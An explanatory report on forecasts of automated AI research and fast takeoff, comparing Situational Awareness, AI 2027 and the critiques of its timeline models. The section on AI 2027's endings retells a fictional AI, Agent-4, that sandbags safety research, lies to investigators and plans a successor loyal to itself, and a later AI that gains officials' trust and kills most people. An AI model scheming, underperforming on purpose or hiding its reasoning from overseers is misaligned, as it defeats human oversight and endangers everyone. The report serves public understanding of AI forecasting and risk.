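# Short AI timelines and fast takeoff through automated AI research

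## What the scenarios claim, and the ideas needed to follow them

Since 2024, a number of forecasters and AI researchers have argued that within a few years some company will build AI that can automate AI research. They also argue that this AI will help build a better one, which will help build a better one again, and that this process will lead to superintelligence in about a year. Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

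Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team who then founded an investment firm, argued for both short timelines and fast takeoff in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays from June 2024. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), described it as speculative but useful as a synthesis of conversations among senior people in Silicon Valley. Ten months later, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presented a similar view as a story with specific dates and two endings.

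In this literature, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Takeoff is the period from AI that automates much of AI research to superintelligence, and a fast takeoff lasts about a year or less. A person can expect a short timeline without a fast takeoff, or a fast takeoff without a short timeline. For example, someone might expect automated research in 2028 but a slow takeoff, because each later improvement will be much harder to find than the last. Another person might not expect automated research until 2045, but think superintelligence will follow within a few months.

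Writers also measure takeoff from different starting points. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, counts about a year from the automation of coding to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner counts perhaps less than a year from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do an AI researcher's whole job. Lifland's year therefore covers more progress, since it includes automating the rest of the researcher's job.

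### Training, inference and effective compute

Companies train a large AI model by running a program that works through enormous amounts of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model performs well. The amount of arithmetic this takes is called training computation, or training compute. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI of about 4 × 10²¹ operations for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023. By these estimates, training compute grew by three to four orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

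Better algorithms can partly substitute for more chips. Suppose a new method reaches the old performance with a tenth of the computation. A company that spends its old budget on the new method gets a model that would previously have cost ten times as much to train, so its effective compute has risen tenfold on the same machines. Effective compute is C × A, where C is the physical computation and A is the efficiency of the algorithms relative to some starting year. Aschenbrenner estimated that each factor grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, so their product grows about tenfold a year. He separately counted "unhobbling", his term for changes that make a model's existing abilities more useful, such as giving a chatbot tools or letting it reason step by step.

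Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program. It determines the size of the automated workforce, because a company can train an AI researcher once and then run as many copies as its chips allow. In his second essay, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimated that the chips of 2027 might run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. He offered the figure only as a plausibility check, and it rests on loose assumptions, including that a person thinks at about 100 tokens (word fragments) a minute.

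*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a later, lower estimate. It estimates that one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers on its existing chips, compared with the thousands such companies employ. This assumes that AI reaches expert level at research while costing about as much to run as the systems of 2026. The paper's more than twenty authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people from OpenAI and Anthropic.

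### Why a software loop can turn quickly

AI can speed up AI progress by advancing hardware or software. Hardware advances give developers better computers or more of them. Software advances improve the algorithms, data, code and working methods developers use to build capable models on those computers.

The routes differ mostly in how long it takes to put an improvement to use. If an AI designs a better chip, a manufacturer still has to produce it in volume and someone has to build a data centre to house it. Chan and colleagues estimate that such cycles take years. If an AI finds a better training method, the company trains a new model on chips it already owns and sets copies of it to work on the next improvement almost at once. AI research also needs no physical laboratory. Aschenbrenner describes the job as reading the literature, thinking of questions, writing experiments and interpreting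 the results, all of which a researcher can do on a computer.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses "generation time" for the time one AI system takes to produce an improved successor, which is one trip round the loop. If that takes three months, the loop goes round eight times in two years, by which time a new chip plant may still be under construction. The software route also has delays. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more, although developers can also keep improving a finished model without retraining it from the start.

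A software intelligence explosion is a process in which better algorithms, data and code compress years of AI progress into months while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. The stock may still grow, but the argument doesn't depend on that growth. Each software advance helps produce the next in two ways. A more efficient model lets the company run more copies on the same machines, and a more capable model makes each copy a better researcher.

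Forecasters express the resulting speed as a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. In *AI 2027* the multiplier reaches 1.5 by early 2026, so twelve months bring as much software progress as human researchers alone would make in eighteen. Aschenbrenner's central claim amounts to a multiplier of ten or more, a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. The multiplier covers only software. On Aschenbrenner's trend figures, a tenfold speed-up raises algorithmic growth from half an order of magnitude a year to five, while chips still add half an order of magnitude a year. Effective compute therefore grows only 5.5 times as fast as before.

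A large initial multiplier does not guarantee that the loop will keep accelerating. Ideas may get harder to find, experiments may run short of computation or data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some steps take a fixed time however many researchers work on them. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that AI had not yet raised research productivity enough to set off an explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching the threshold. They found the evidence on most of these obstacles mixed or indirect.

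### From Good's argument to dated scenarios

The underlying idea dates to the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Ord points out that Good's passage only implies that the process repeats, with each machine building a successor that is better at building machines.

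Ord and others now call the process recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term broadly, including cases where people still do nearly all the work or the gains soon fade. A company can therefore truthfully report recursive self-improvement without any sign of an intelligence explosion.

Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build his machine within the twentieth century, according to the entry *I. J. Good* in an online record of superintelligence predictions. He also supposed that its designers would first have to understand more about the human brain or human thought. Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec around 2000 later put the loop into equations. They modelled a hardware loop, in which AI labour speeds up the improvement of computer chips.

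The scenarios after 2023 differ from this older work in how much they commit to. Aschenbrenner extends measured trends in computation and algorithms, without relying on a theory of the brain, and concludes that it is "strikingly plausible" that models will be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. In his slower variant, the last parts of the job take longer to automate, the tenfold speed-up comes by 2028, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the decade.

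*AI 2027* goes further and names the steps in order. The first is the superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding work of AI research as well as the best human coder, much faster and in many copies. Next is the superhuman AI researcher, which can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, and then superintelligence. Forethought, a research organisation, starts its model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* from full automation. It defines this as AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which amounts to 900 times as much thinking for each researcher replaced. The authors warn that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence their results.

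Kokotajlo, who was already known as a forecaster for his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, led the work on *AI 2027*. He had left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. Lifland, a competitive forecaster, focused on the timeline and takeoff estimates that accompany the story. Thomas Larsen, founder of the Center for AI Policy, drafted much of the narrative, and Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard, forecast chips and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable.

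### What the authors of AI 2027 believed when they published it

The title names a year, and many readers took the year for the forecast. The authors had in mind a spread of probabilities over many years, which no single date can convey. An invented example shows how far apart the possible summaries can lie. Suppose a forecaster rules out automated AI research before 2027 and then assigns these chances:

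| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance of arrival by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 | 25% (5% each year) | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | |

The mode, or most likely year, is 2027. The median, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, falls in 2030. The forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year and still give it only a 20% chance. Forecasts of new technology are often skewed this way, because arrival can slip by decades but cannot come earlier than the present. For this forecaster, a story set in 2027 is an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning that 80% of the probability is on something slower.

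A conditional forecast is the probability of one event given that another has happened. Suppose the same forecaster, who gives automated research a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, thinks that such an arrival would have a 60 percent chance of leading to superintelligence within a year. The chance of the whole sequence is then 12 percent. A forecast also changes as time passes. If 2027 ends without automated research, the remaining probabilities scale up to total 100 percent, which moves the mode to 2028 and the median to the end of 2031. The median is now more than a year later, although the forecaster has learned only that automated research did not arrive in 2027.

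The real figures followed much the same pattern. When Kokotajlo and Lifland began the first draft in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode, that the rest of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and that readers might treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published later, gives Lifland's April 2025 medians as 2030 for the superhuman coder and 2031 for AGI. Two versions of the team's published model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland set his later because he thought the model might rest on confused reasoning or leave something out.

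The story kept its dates partly because, as Lifland told AXRP, moving events by a year or two or changing the speed of takeoff would have required a lot of rewriting. The timeline and takeoff forecasts therefore served mainly to explain the authors' reasoning and changed the plot little. This was not secret in April 2025, but it was easy to miss. The foreword called the scenario "our best guess", and there was no note explaining that 2027 was the authors' mode until Kokotajlo and colleagues added one in November 2025.

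The authors are also less confident about later parts of the story. On the scenario website's *About Us* page, they describe April 2027, when the fictional company has just built a superhuman coder, as the last point that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. Everything after that depends on the coder existing and on what governments then do. Some details were unlikely from the start. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the particular goals that the story assigns to its AIs.

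Forecasters who use a computer model often quote another summary figure, the date the model produces when every input is set to its median. That date can differ noticeably from the model's median date, which comes from running the model many times with inputs drawn from their full ranges. According to the AI Futures Project, several newspapers took a date of the first kind from its later model, run with Lifland's inputs, compared it with the 2027 mode, and mistakenly reported the difference as a delay in Kokotajlo's forecast.

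## How Situational Awareness and AI 2027 get from present AI to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is an argument with a few growth rates in it, while *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a month-by-month story about one fictional company, with numbers for each step. In both, people extend the trends of the early 2020s until an AI can do AI research, and the AI then does most of that research.

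### Aschenbrenner's count to 2027

Aschenbrenner bases his case for an early date on growth in effective compute. He estimates, in orders of magnitude (OOMs), how much it grew in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and how much it will grow in the next four. At his trend rates of about 0.5 OOMs a year each for computation and algorithms, effective compute would grow by a total of four OOMs, or ten-thousandfold, from 2023 to 2027. He puts the range at three to six OOMs, with a best guess of about five, because he allows for companies spending faster and algorithms improving faster than the trend.

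Aschenbrenner bases the computation half of his projection on what companies were planning to build. He reports that in the year before June 2024, talk in San Francisco moved from $10 billion computing clusters to $100 billion clusters, and then to trillion-dollar ones. He extrapolates that the largest cluster of 2030 would cost more than a trillion dollars and use over a fifth of the electricity that the United States now produces. He doesn't expect growth at that rate to continue for long afterwards, because companies will run out of money and power to add, and researchers will have found the easier algorithmic gains. He therefore thinks AGI is likely this decade, but that if it has not come by about 2030, the wait could be much longer.

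To estimate what models will be able to do with more effective compute, Aschenbrenner compares them with schoolchildren. He puts GPT-2 at roughly the level of a preschooler and GPT-4 at roughly the level of a smart high-schooler. Another jump of the same size, he argues, should lead to "models as smart as PhDs or experts that can work beside us as coworkers". He expects such a model to work like a remote employee who can be left to get on with a project. If the project is AI research, the model is an automated AI researcher, which he expects by about 2027.

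### The weak points in the count

The sum leaves less margin than it seems to. Aschenbrenner puts the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 4.5 to 6 OOMs of effective compute, and the trend alone supplies four for the next jump. If the true figure is three, the bottom of his range, the new jump falls short of the old one by a factor of 30 to 1,000. The gap arises because he projects that training compute will grow by 0.5 OOMs a year, while the Epoch AI estimates he cites show that it grew 2,000-fold to 10,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or 0.8 to 1 OOMs a year. To repeat the jump by 2027, companies have to exceed the trend or get the rest from making models more useful as agents.

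Aschenbrenner also named a shortage of training data as a major uncertainty. Companies had used much of the good text on the internet by 2024, and a company with ten times the chips gains less if it has to train on the same text again. He expected researchers to find a way around this, for instance by having models produce their own training data, but admitted they might fail.

The comparison with schoolchildren is harder to defend. Aschenbrenner's evidence for "smart high-schooler" is largely exam results, since GPT-4 beat most high-school students on tests such as the SAT. Exams reward knowledge and short chains of reasoning, but they hardly test whether someone can do what a researcher must, which is to pursue a question for weeks, notice when an experiment has gone wrong, and decide what to try instead. The model that AI 2027 imagines for early 2026 doesn't match any school age. It knows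 more facts than any person and solves clearly specified programming problems very quickly, yet it is bad at simple tasks that take a long time, such as finishing a video game it has not seen before.

Even if GPT-4 did match a high-school student, there is no reason to expect equal steps in effective compute to produce equal steps in schooling, so two points on this informal scale can't show how far away the third is. In Aschenbrenner's favour, people who doubted the trend had made poor predictions. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best models scored about 5 percent in 2021 and over 90 percent by 2024, much sooner than forecasters had expected. This is good evidence that more effective compute keeps producing more ability on problems with checkable answers, but weaker evidence about open-ended research. His argument also requires less than the comparison with schooling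 suggests, because a model that was good only at AI research could start the loop.

The remaining part of Aschenbrenner's sum, unhobbling, has no agreed unit. He thinks that changes such as tools, longer memory and training in step-by-step reasoning have helped at least roughly as much as the growth in computation or the improvement in algorithms, though he says it is hard to put them on the same scale. So, by his own account, his estimate for a large share of the distance to an automated researcher rests on judgement rather than a measured trend.

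Situational Awareness expects the gains to come from models that can reason for longer. GPT-4 could make good use of a few hundred tokens of reasoning on a problem, which the essays equate with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would equal several months of work. A model that could plan, check its work and recover from errors over that length would gain about four orders of magnitude in usable thinking time without knowing anything more. This was one of the essays' better predictions, as OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, in December 2024. But the essays predicted only the direction of progress, and they give no way to calculate how much reasoning time an AI needs before it can replace a researcher.

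### A decade of algorithms in a year

Aschenbrenner argues that once there is one automated researcher, a company could run many copies of it. His rough figure is 100 million, compared with the hundreds or thousands of researchers that leading companies employ. Unlike a person, each copy could also read every paper in the field, remember the results of every experiment the company has run, and share what it has learned directly with the others.

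Aschenbrenner expects this workforce to make a decade of algorithmic progress, or about five orders of magnitude (OOMs), in a year or less. He regards this tenfold speed-up as a conservative estimate for a workforce at least tens of thousands of times larger. The claim holds even if most of the extra labour is lost to waiting for chips, duplicated effort and ideas that are harder to find. He replies separately to the most serious of these difficulties, the objection that experiments need scarce computation.

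Five OOMs is about the size of the whole jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner concludes that the same jump again, starting from an AI as capable as a human expert, would produce superintelligence. He is again relying on the comparison with schoolchildren, which has no level above an expert. Nobody knows what lies as far above an expert researcher as a high-school student lies above a preschooler, or whether five OOMs would reach it. The tenfold speed-up and the arrival of superintelligence are therefore separate claims. A company could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year and end up with an AI that is still only as capable as a human expert, but much less expensive to run.

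### From Agent-1 to Agent-5

AI 2027 divides this second stage into smaller steps. Its fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of models called Agents, and its competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain trains its models to be especially good at AI research because automating more of its own research lets it pull further ahead of its American rivals and China. The figures below come from AI 2027, and the progress multiplier covers algorithms only.

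| Date in the story | System | Copies | Progress multiplier | What the human staff do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | No figure | 1.5 | Break work into small tasks and supervise closely |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Thousands by March | 3 | Each researcher manages a team of AIs |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, the superhuman coder | 200,000 | 4 | Manage the AIs and choose the research |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 250,000 | 10 | Only the best researchers still contribute much |
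| September 2027 | Agent-4, the superhuman AI researcher | 300,000 | 50 | Follow events much as a board of directors does |
| November 2027, race ending | Agent-5 | 400,000 | No figure | Approve major decisions |

Up to the end of 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends. OpenBrain has trained its latest public model with 10²⁷ operations, and its new data centres can train one with 10²⁸, about 500 times what GPT-4 took. The authors consider this part much better grounded than the rest, but its starting point was probably too high. The AI Futures Project later wrote that the scenario had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up work in early 2025. METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, had not yet published its trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools.

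In January 2027, OpenBrain stops training in separate rounds and starts updating Agent-2 every day on data that the previous day's version produced. Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments. Its research taste, meaning its skill at choosing which experiments are worth running, only matches that of a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff. So people still decide what to work on, and each of them now has a team of AIs to carry it out. OpenBrain uses Agent-2 for its own research and does not release it.

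The Agent-2 copies then help make two discoveries that lead to Agent-3. One lets a model think without putting its thoughts into words. An ordinary model can carry a line of reasoning forward only by writing text and reading it back, and each token holds about 17 bits of information. A model that passes its internal numbers back to itself can carry more than a thousand times as much information. AI 2027 calls this form of thought "neuralese", and people can't read it.

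The other discovery is a better version of a method called iterated distillation and amplification. OpenBrain lets a model use a lot of computation on a problem, perhaps by running many copies for a long time, and keeps the best answers. It then trains a new model to reach those answers quickly. The new model does even better when given the same extra computation, and the company repeats the cycle. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to play Go at a superhuman level in much the same way.

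Agent-3 writes code as well as the best human coder, and its 200,000 copies do the work of 50,000 such coders thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Research speeds up only from three times the human pace to four, because coding is just one part of the work. The copies matter more once OpenBrain has them build training exercises for the skills Agent-3 lacks. In these exercises, about a thousand copies have to work together to make research progress using a few hundred chips. By June, this training has raised research to ten times the human pace. If OpenBrain then dismissed all its human researchers, the work would slow down by half.

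The pace of AI 2027's scenario depends heavily on those exercises. A computer can tell with certainty who won a game of Go, but there is no such test for research taste, and it may take months to find out whether a choice of experiment was wise. AI 2027 assumes that by 2027 the models judge each other's work well enough for the method to succeed anyway. If they don't, OpenBrain still has a superb coder and a fourfold speed-up, but progress slows in the spring of 2027. The scenario depends less on neuralese, for which AI 2027 suggests several substitutes that would serve the plot equally well. As far as Kokotajlo and colleagues knew, no leading company used neuralese in its best models in 2025, probably because it made training less efficient.

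In the story, Agent-4 follows in September. A single copy running at human speed is better at AI research than any person, and 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human speed. Algorithmic progress speeds up only 50 times, to a year's worth every week, because OpenBrain is short of computation for experiments.

If each multiplier holds until the next one AI 2027 gives, including 25 for August, OpenBrain makes about thirteen and a half years of algorithmic progress at the human pace between January and the end of October 2027. That is somewhat more than Aschenbrenner's decade in a year. A little over five of those years come by the end of August, and more than eight come in September and October. Most of the explosion therefore depends on Agent-4, and in particular on the multiplier of 50, which is the step furthest from anything that existed when AI 2027 was written.

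In AI 2027, AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything in the course of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this pace roughly their median guess and think it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. At five times slower, the transition would take about five years, which is not a fast takeoff.

### The vote that separates the endings

By the autumn of 2027 OpenBrain has reasons to stop, but competition from China gives it a reason to hurry. Chinese spies stole Agent-2 in February, and the Chinese government has gathered its best researchers around a company called DeepCent. In August DeepCent is only two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 compared with OpenBrain's 25. It has about half as much computing power because the US limits chip exports.

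The reason to stop is that Agent-4 has ended up with goals that differ from those OpenBrain wrote down for it, and it plans to build a successor that will serve Agent-4. OpenBrain trained it mainly to succeed at difficult tasks and could reward honesty only where it could check the answers. The safety team finds a clue to the problem when adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research tasks, as if they had been putting part of their ability into doing those tasks badly. In October, an insider leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The government sets up a joint Oversight Committee with OpenBrain to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

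In the race ending, the oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick repairs that remove the warning signs but leave the cause. Agent-4 works out how its own network operates and rewrites much of it in a cleaner form, producing Agent-5 in November. The scenario dates superintelligence to December 2027. Agent-5 gains officials' trust by being extremely useful to them. In 2028 the United States and China give it and its Chinese counterpart special economic zones full of robot factories, which are producing a million robots a month by the end of the year. The two AIs then agree on a joint successor, which kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

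In the slowdown ending, the committee instead votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question the copies separately and catch them in contradictory lies. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, which reasons in ordinary English that people can read. The switch slows research. AI 2027 gives Safer-1 a multiplier of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4 by that time.

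To keep the lead over China despite this, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. The government closes the advanced AI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. OpenBrain still reaches superintelligence in April 2028 with Safer-4, which remains under human control. The slowdown delays superintelligence by about four months, so takeoff is fast even in this more cautious ending.

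### What the two scenarios share

Situational Awareness and AI 2027 rely on the same central mechanism, a loop in which AI systems improve AI software using chips an AI company already owns. Both describe the United States racing China and treat the theft of models and research secrets as a serious danger. They differ on several other things that affect the speed of takeoff.

Aschenbrenner allows up to a year to get from an AI that can do a researcher's whole job to superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December, nine months after the superhuman coder. But the superhuman AI researcher, which matches Aschenbrenner's starting point, arrives in August, so the comparable takeoff in the race ending lasts four months. *AI 2027* also gets more speed from less labour. Agent-4's copies amount to some 15 million researchers at human speed and multiply progress by 50, while Aschenbrenner's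 100 million multiply it by 10 or more. *AI 2027* assumes that each copy is better than the best human researcher, whereas Aschenbrenner set out to claim only as much as his argument needed.

Aschenbrenner gives the government a much larger role than *AI 2027* does. He expects the United States to have some kind of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he finds it implausible that officials would leave superintelligence to a private start-up. The leading companies would combine their efforts within that project. In *AI 2027*, an adviser suggests nationalising OpenBrain in February 2027, but the President declines. The government tightens security and later joins the Oversight Committee, but OpenBrain remains a company with competitors. The American projects merge only in the slowdown ending, to make up for the time lost to safety work.

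They also differ on whether people can control the AI they build. Aschenbrenner thinks people can solve the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than themselves, although a rapid intelligence explosion could leave too little time to do it. Kokotajlo and colleagues treat failure as the default. In their story, OpenBrain loses control of Agent-4 through ordinary training under commercial pressure, and the committee finds out only because Agent-4 gets caught. They think it very plausible that a real system of that kind would not get caught.

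## How the arrival of automated coding is forecast

In *AI 2027*, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, sets out the calculations behind that date. Under its definition, a company has a superhuman coder if 5 percent of its computing power is enough to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents don't have to be good at choosing experiments.

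Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to estimate when automated coding would arrive, and three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave their own figures for the second. Both methods rely on measurements that METR had just published.

### What a time horizon measures

METR times skilled people on a set of software and AI research tasks, then has AI systems attempt the same tasks and works out how their success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person an hour. The model itself may need only a few minutes, since the hour measures the task's difficulty.

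METR found that raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent cut the horizon to about a fifth. Lifland and Jurkovic used the 80 percent horizon and started from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which it was 15 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and about every three and a half months from 2024, though the faster rate was based on few models.

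An hour on this scale can represent less than an hour of an engineer's normal work, because the people METR timed were competent but not always experts, and they didn't know the code beforehand. When METR gave them problems from its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. They also failed often enough that their own time horizon was only about 90 minutes. Jurkovic therefore thought AI might outperform people at many coding tasks well before its horizon reached weeks or months.

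### From a horizon to a date

The first method, time-horizon extension, continues the trend until the horizon reaches the length the forecaster thinks a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of working time. Lifland thought an AI would need a horizon of about six months on real coding work. He raised this to ten years on METR's tasks, partly because they leave out much of what makes real work hard, such as having no quick way to check the result. His 80 percent range ran from one month to 1,200 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, his ten-year figure is about 80 times Jurkovic's.

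Lifland and Jurkovic both used a median doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-term and recent trends. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance to exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays the same, and 45 percent to superexponential growth, in which each doubling comes sooner than the last. Jurkovic gave exponential growth 50 percent and superexponential growth 40 percent. Both left 10 percent for growth that slows down.

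In the superexponential case of the AI 2027 timelines forecast, each doubling of the length of tasks AI can complete takes 10 percent less time than the one before. One reason it gives is that, for people at least, going from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Another is the faster recent trend in METR's measurements.

In a simplified example, the horizon is 15 minutes at the start of March 2025 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Every later doubling also takes 4.5 months on the exponential path, but on the superexponential path the second takes 4.05 months, the third 3.65 and the tenth 1.74.

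| 80 percent time horizon | Doublings needed | Exponential path | Superexponential path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 5 | January 2027 | September 2026 |
| 256 hours, about Jurkovic's target | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 20,000 hours, Lifland's target | 16.3 | April 2031 | March 2028 |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | December 2028 |

Assuming superexponential rather than exponential growth brings Jurkovic's date forward by 16 months and Lifland's by three years. The choice of target then matters much less, because the gap between the two dates shrinks from more than two years to less than eight months.

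The full model adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, then subtracts about one month because companies' internal models are better than their released ones. It also shortens the remaining time to account for AI helping with AI research along the way. Lifland and Jurkovic ran the model many times, drawing most inputs from their ranges. Lifland's median was August 2027, with an 80 percent range from October 2025 to 2039, and Jurkovic's median was also in 2027. Lifland's median is earlier than both of his dates in the table mainly because the model includes AI's help with research.

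### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the second method, which estimates the differences between METR's tasks and real work one by one. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks that a program can score. People given eight hours per task reached a median score of 0.66. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 0.6 when it could keep the best of several attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic set the threshold for completing this step at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human would score. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the best AI scores so far, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026.

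An AI that scored 1.5 would still fall short of a superhuman coder, so the forecasters estimated how long each remaining gap would take to close. The table gives their median estimates in months, assuming the 2024 pace of AI progress.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Working with more than 500,000 lines of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
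| Working from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handling several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialising in an AI company's own projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The model adds up the gaps and again shortens the total to allow for help from AI. The median forecasts were December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch moved its date to 2033 after considering factors outside the model.

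FutureSearch expected AI to master month-long tasks slightly sooner than the other two did. Its date is later because its medians for the other gaps add up to about 62 months, compared with 24.5 for Lifland and 17 for Jurkovic. The largest of these medians is for working without tests. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked theirs about three times. An agent that works by making small changes and checking the score has difficulty when there is no score. FutureSearch also thought that training AI to handle very large programs might require artificial training data that would be hard to produce. Its own post, *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, adds that even a narrow project involves choosing an approach, dividing the work among agents and putting the results together.

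Lifland had some sympathy with this. He wrote that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him, but that it had affected real work less than he would have expected. Nobody could settle the disagreement in 2025, because benchmarks for these later gaps did not exist.

### titotal's criticism and the reply

The most detailed criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal. It covers the code as well as the written forecast.

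The first objection is to the form of the superexponential curve. Each doubling time is a fixed fraction of the last, so even infinitely many doublings take a finite time. This equals the first doubling time divided by the reduction, so 4.5 months divided by 0.1, or 45 months. In the worked example, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. titotal accepted that such a curve could be a fair approximation over a short period, but found no good evidence for choosing it. The original model also fixed the reduction at 10 percent, with no range around it. To show how loosely the data constrained the forecast, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's results. Both fitted well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

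This also makes the superexponential curve insensitive to its starting point. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. In the worked example, the same change adds about 36 doublings, which delays reaching Jurkovic's target by 13 years on the exponential path but only 15 months on the superexponential path.

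titotal's next target was the help that the model assumes from AI before the superhuman coder arrives. The model starts with AI making algorithmic progress about 10 percent faster and increases this smoothly. titotal ran the same formula backwards and found it implied that progress in 2025 was already 66 percent faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was 3 to 30 percent. Because the model applied this help to every path, even its "exponential" path was really superexponential.

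According to titotal, the median superexponential curve also didn't match METR's past data at all once the help from AI was included, and the exponential one matched only loosely. The team had publicised a graph whose curve didn't come from the model. In that graph, each doubling was 15 percent easier than the last, instead of 10, and the results for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were missing. titotal also pointed out that the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves instead of the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores.

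Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded several of these points and awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They apologised for the graph and agreed to make clear that the exponential path sped up too and that they had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgement. They also dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth, that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal had shown that this change, if it mattered at all, meant the true trend was slower than it looked. They accepted that the model might be better without the RE-Bench step.

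They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. In their view, a forecaster has to estimate important factors even when there is no data on them, and theirs was the "least bad" model available. They defended superexponential growth by arguing that extending the horizon from 100 years to 1,000 is probably much easier than extending it from one day to ten. Without superexponential growth, they said, superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would be significantly less likely, but the chance would still be above 10 percent. They hadn't looked closely at the objection about help from AI, partly because Lifland had already revised that part of the model.

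Lifland's May 2025 revision moved his median to February 2029 with the first method and March 2030 with the second. The largest change was to account better for diminishing returns to research. He also gave the 10 percent reduction a range and let superexponential growth start later in many runs.

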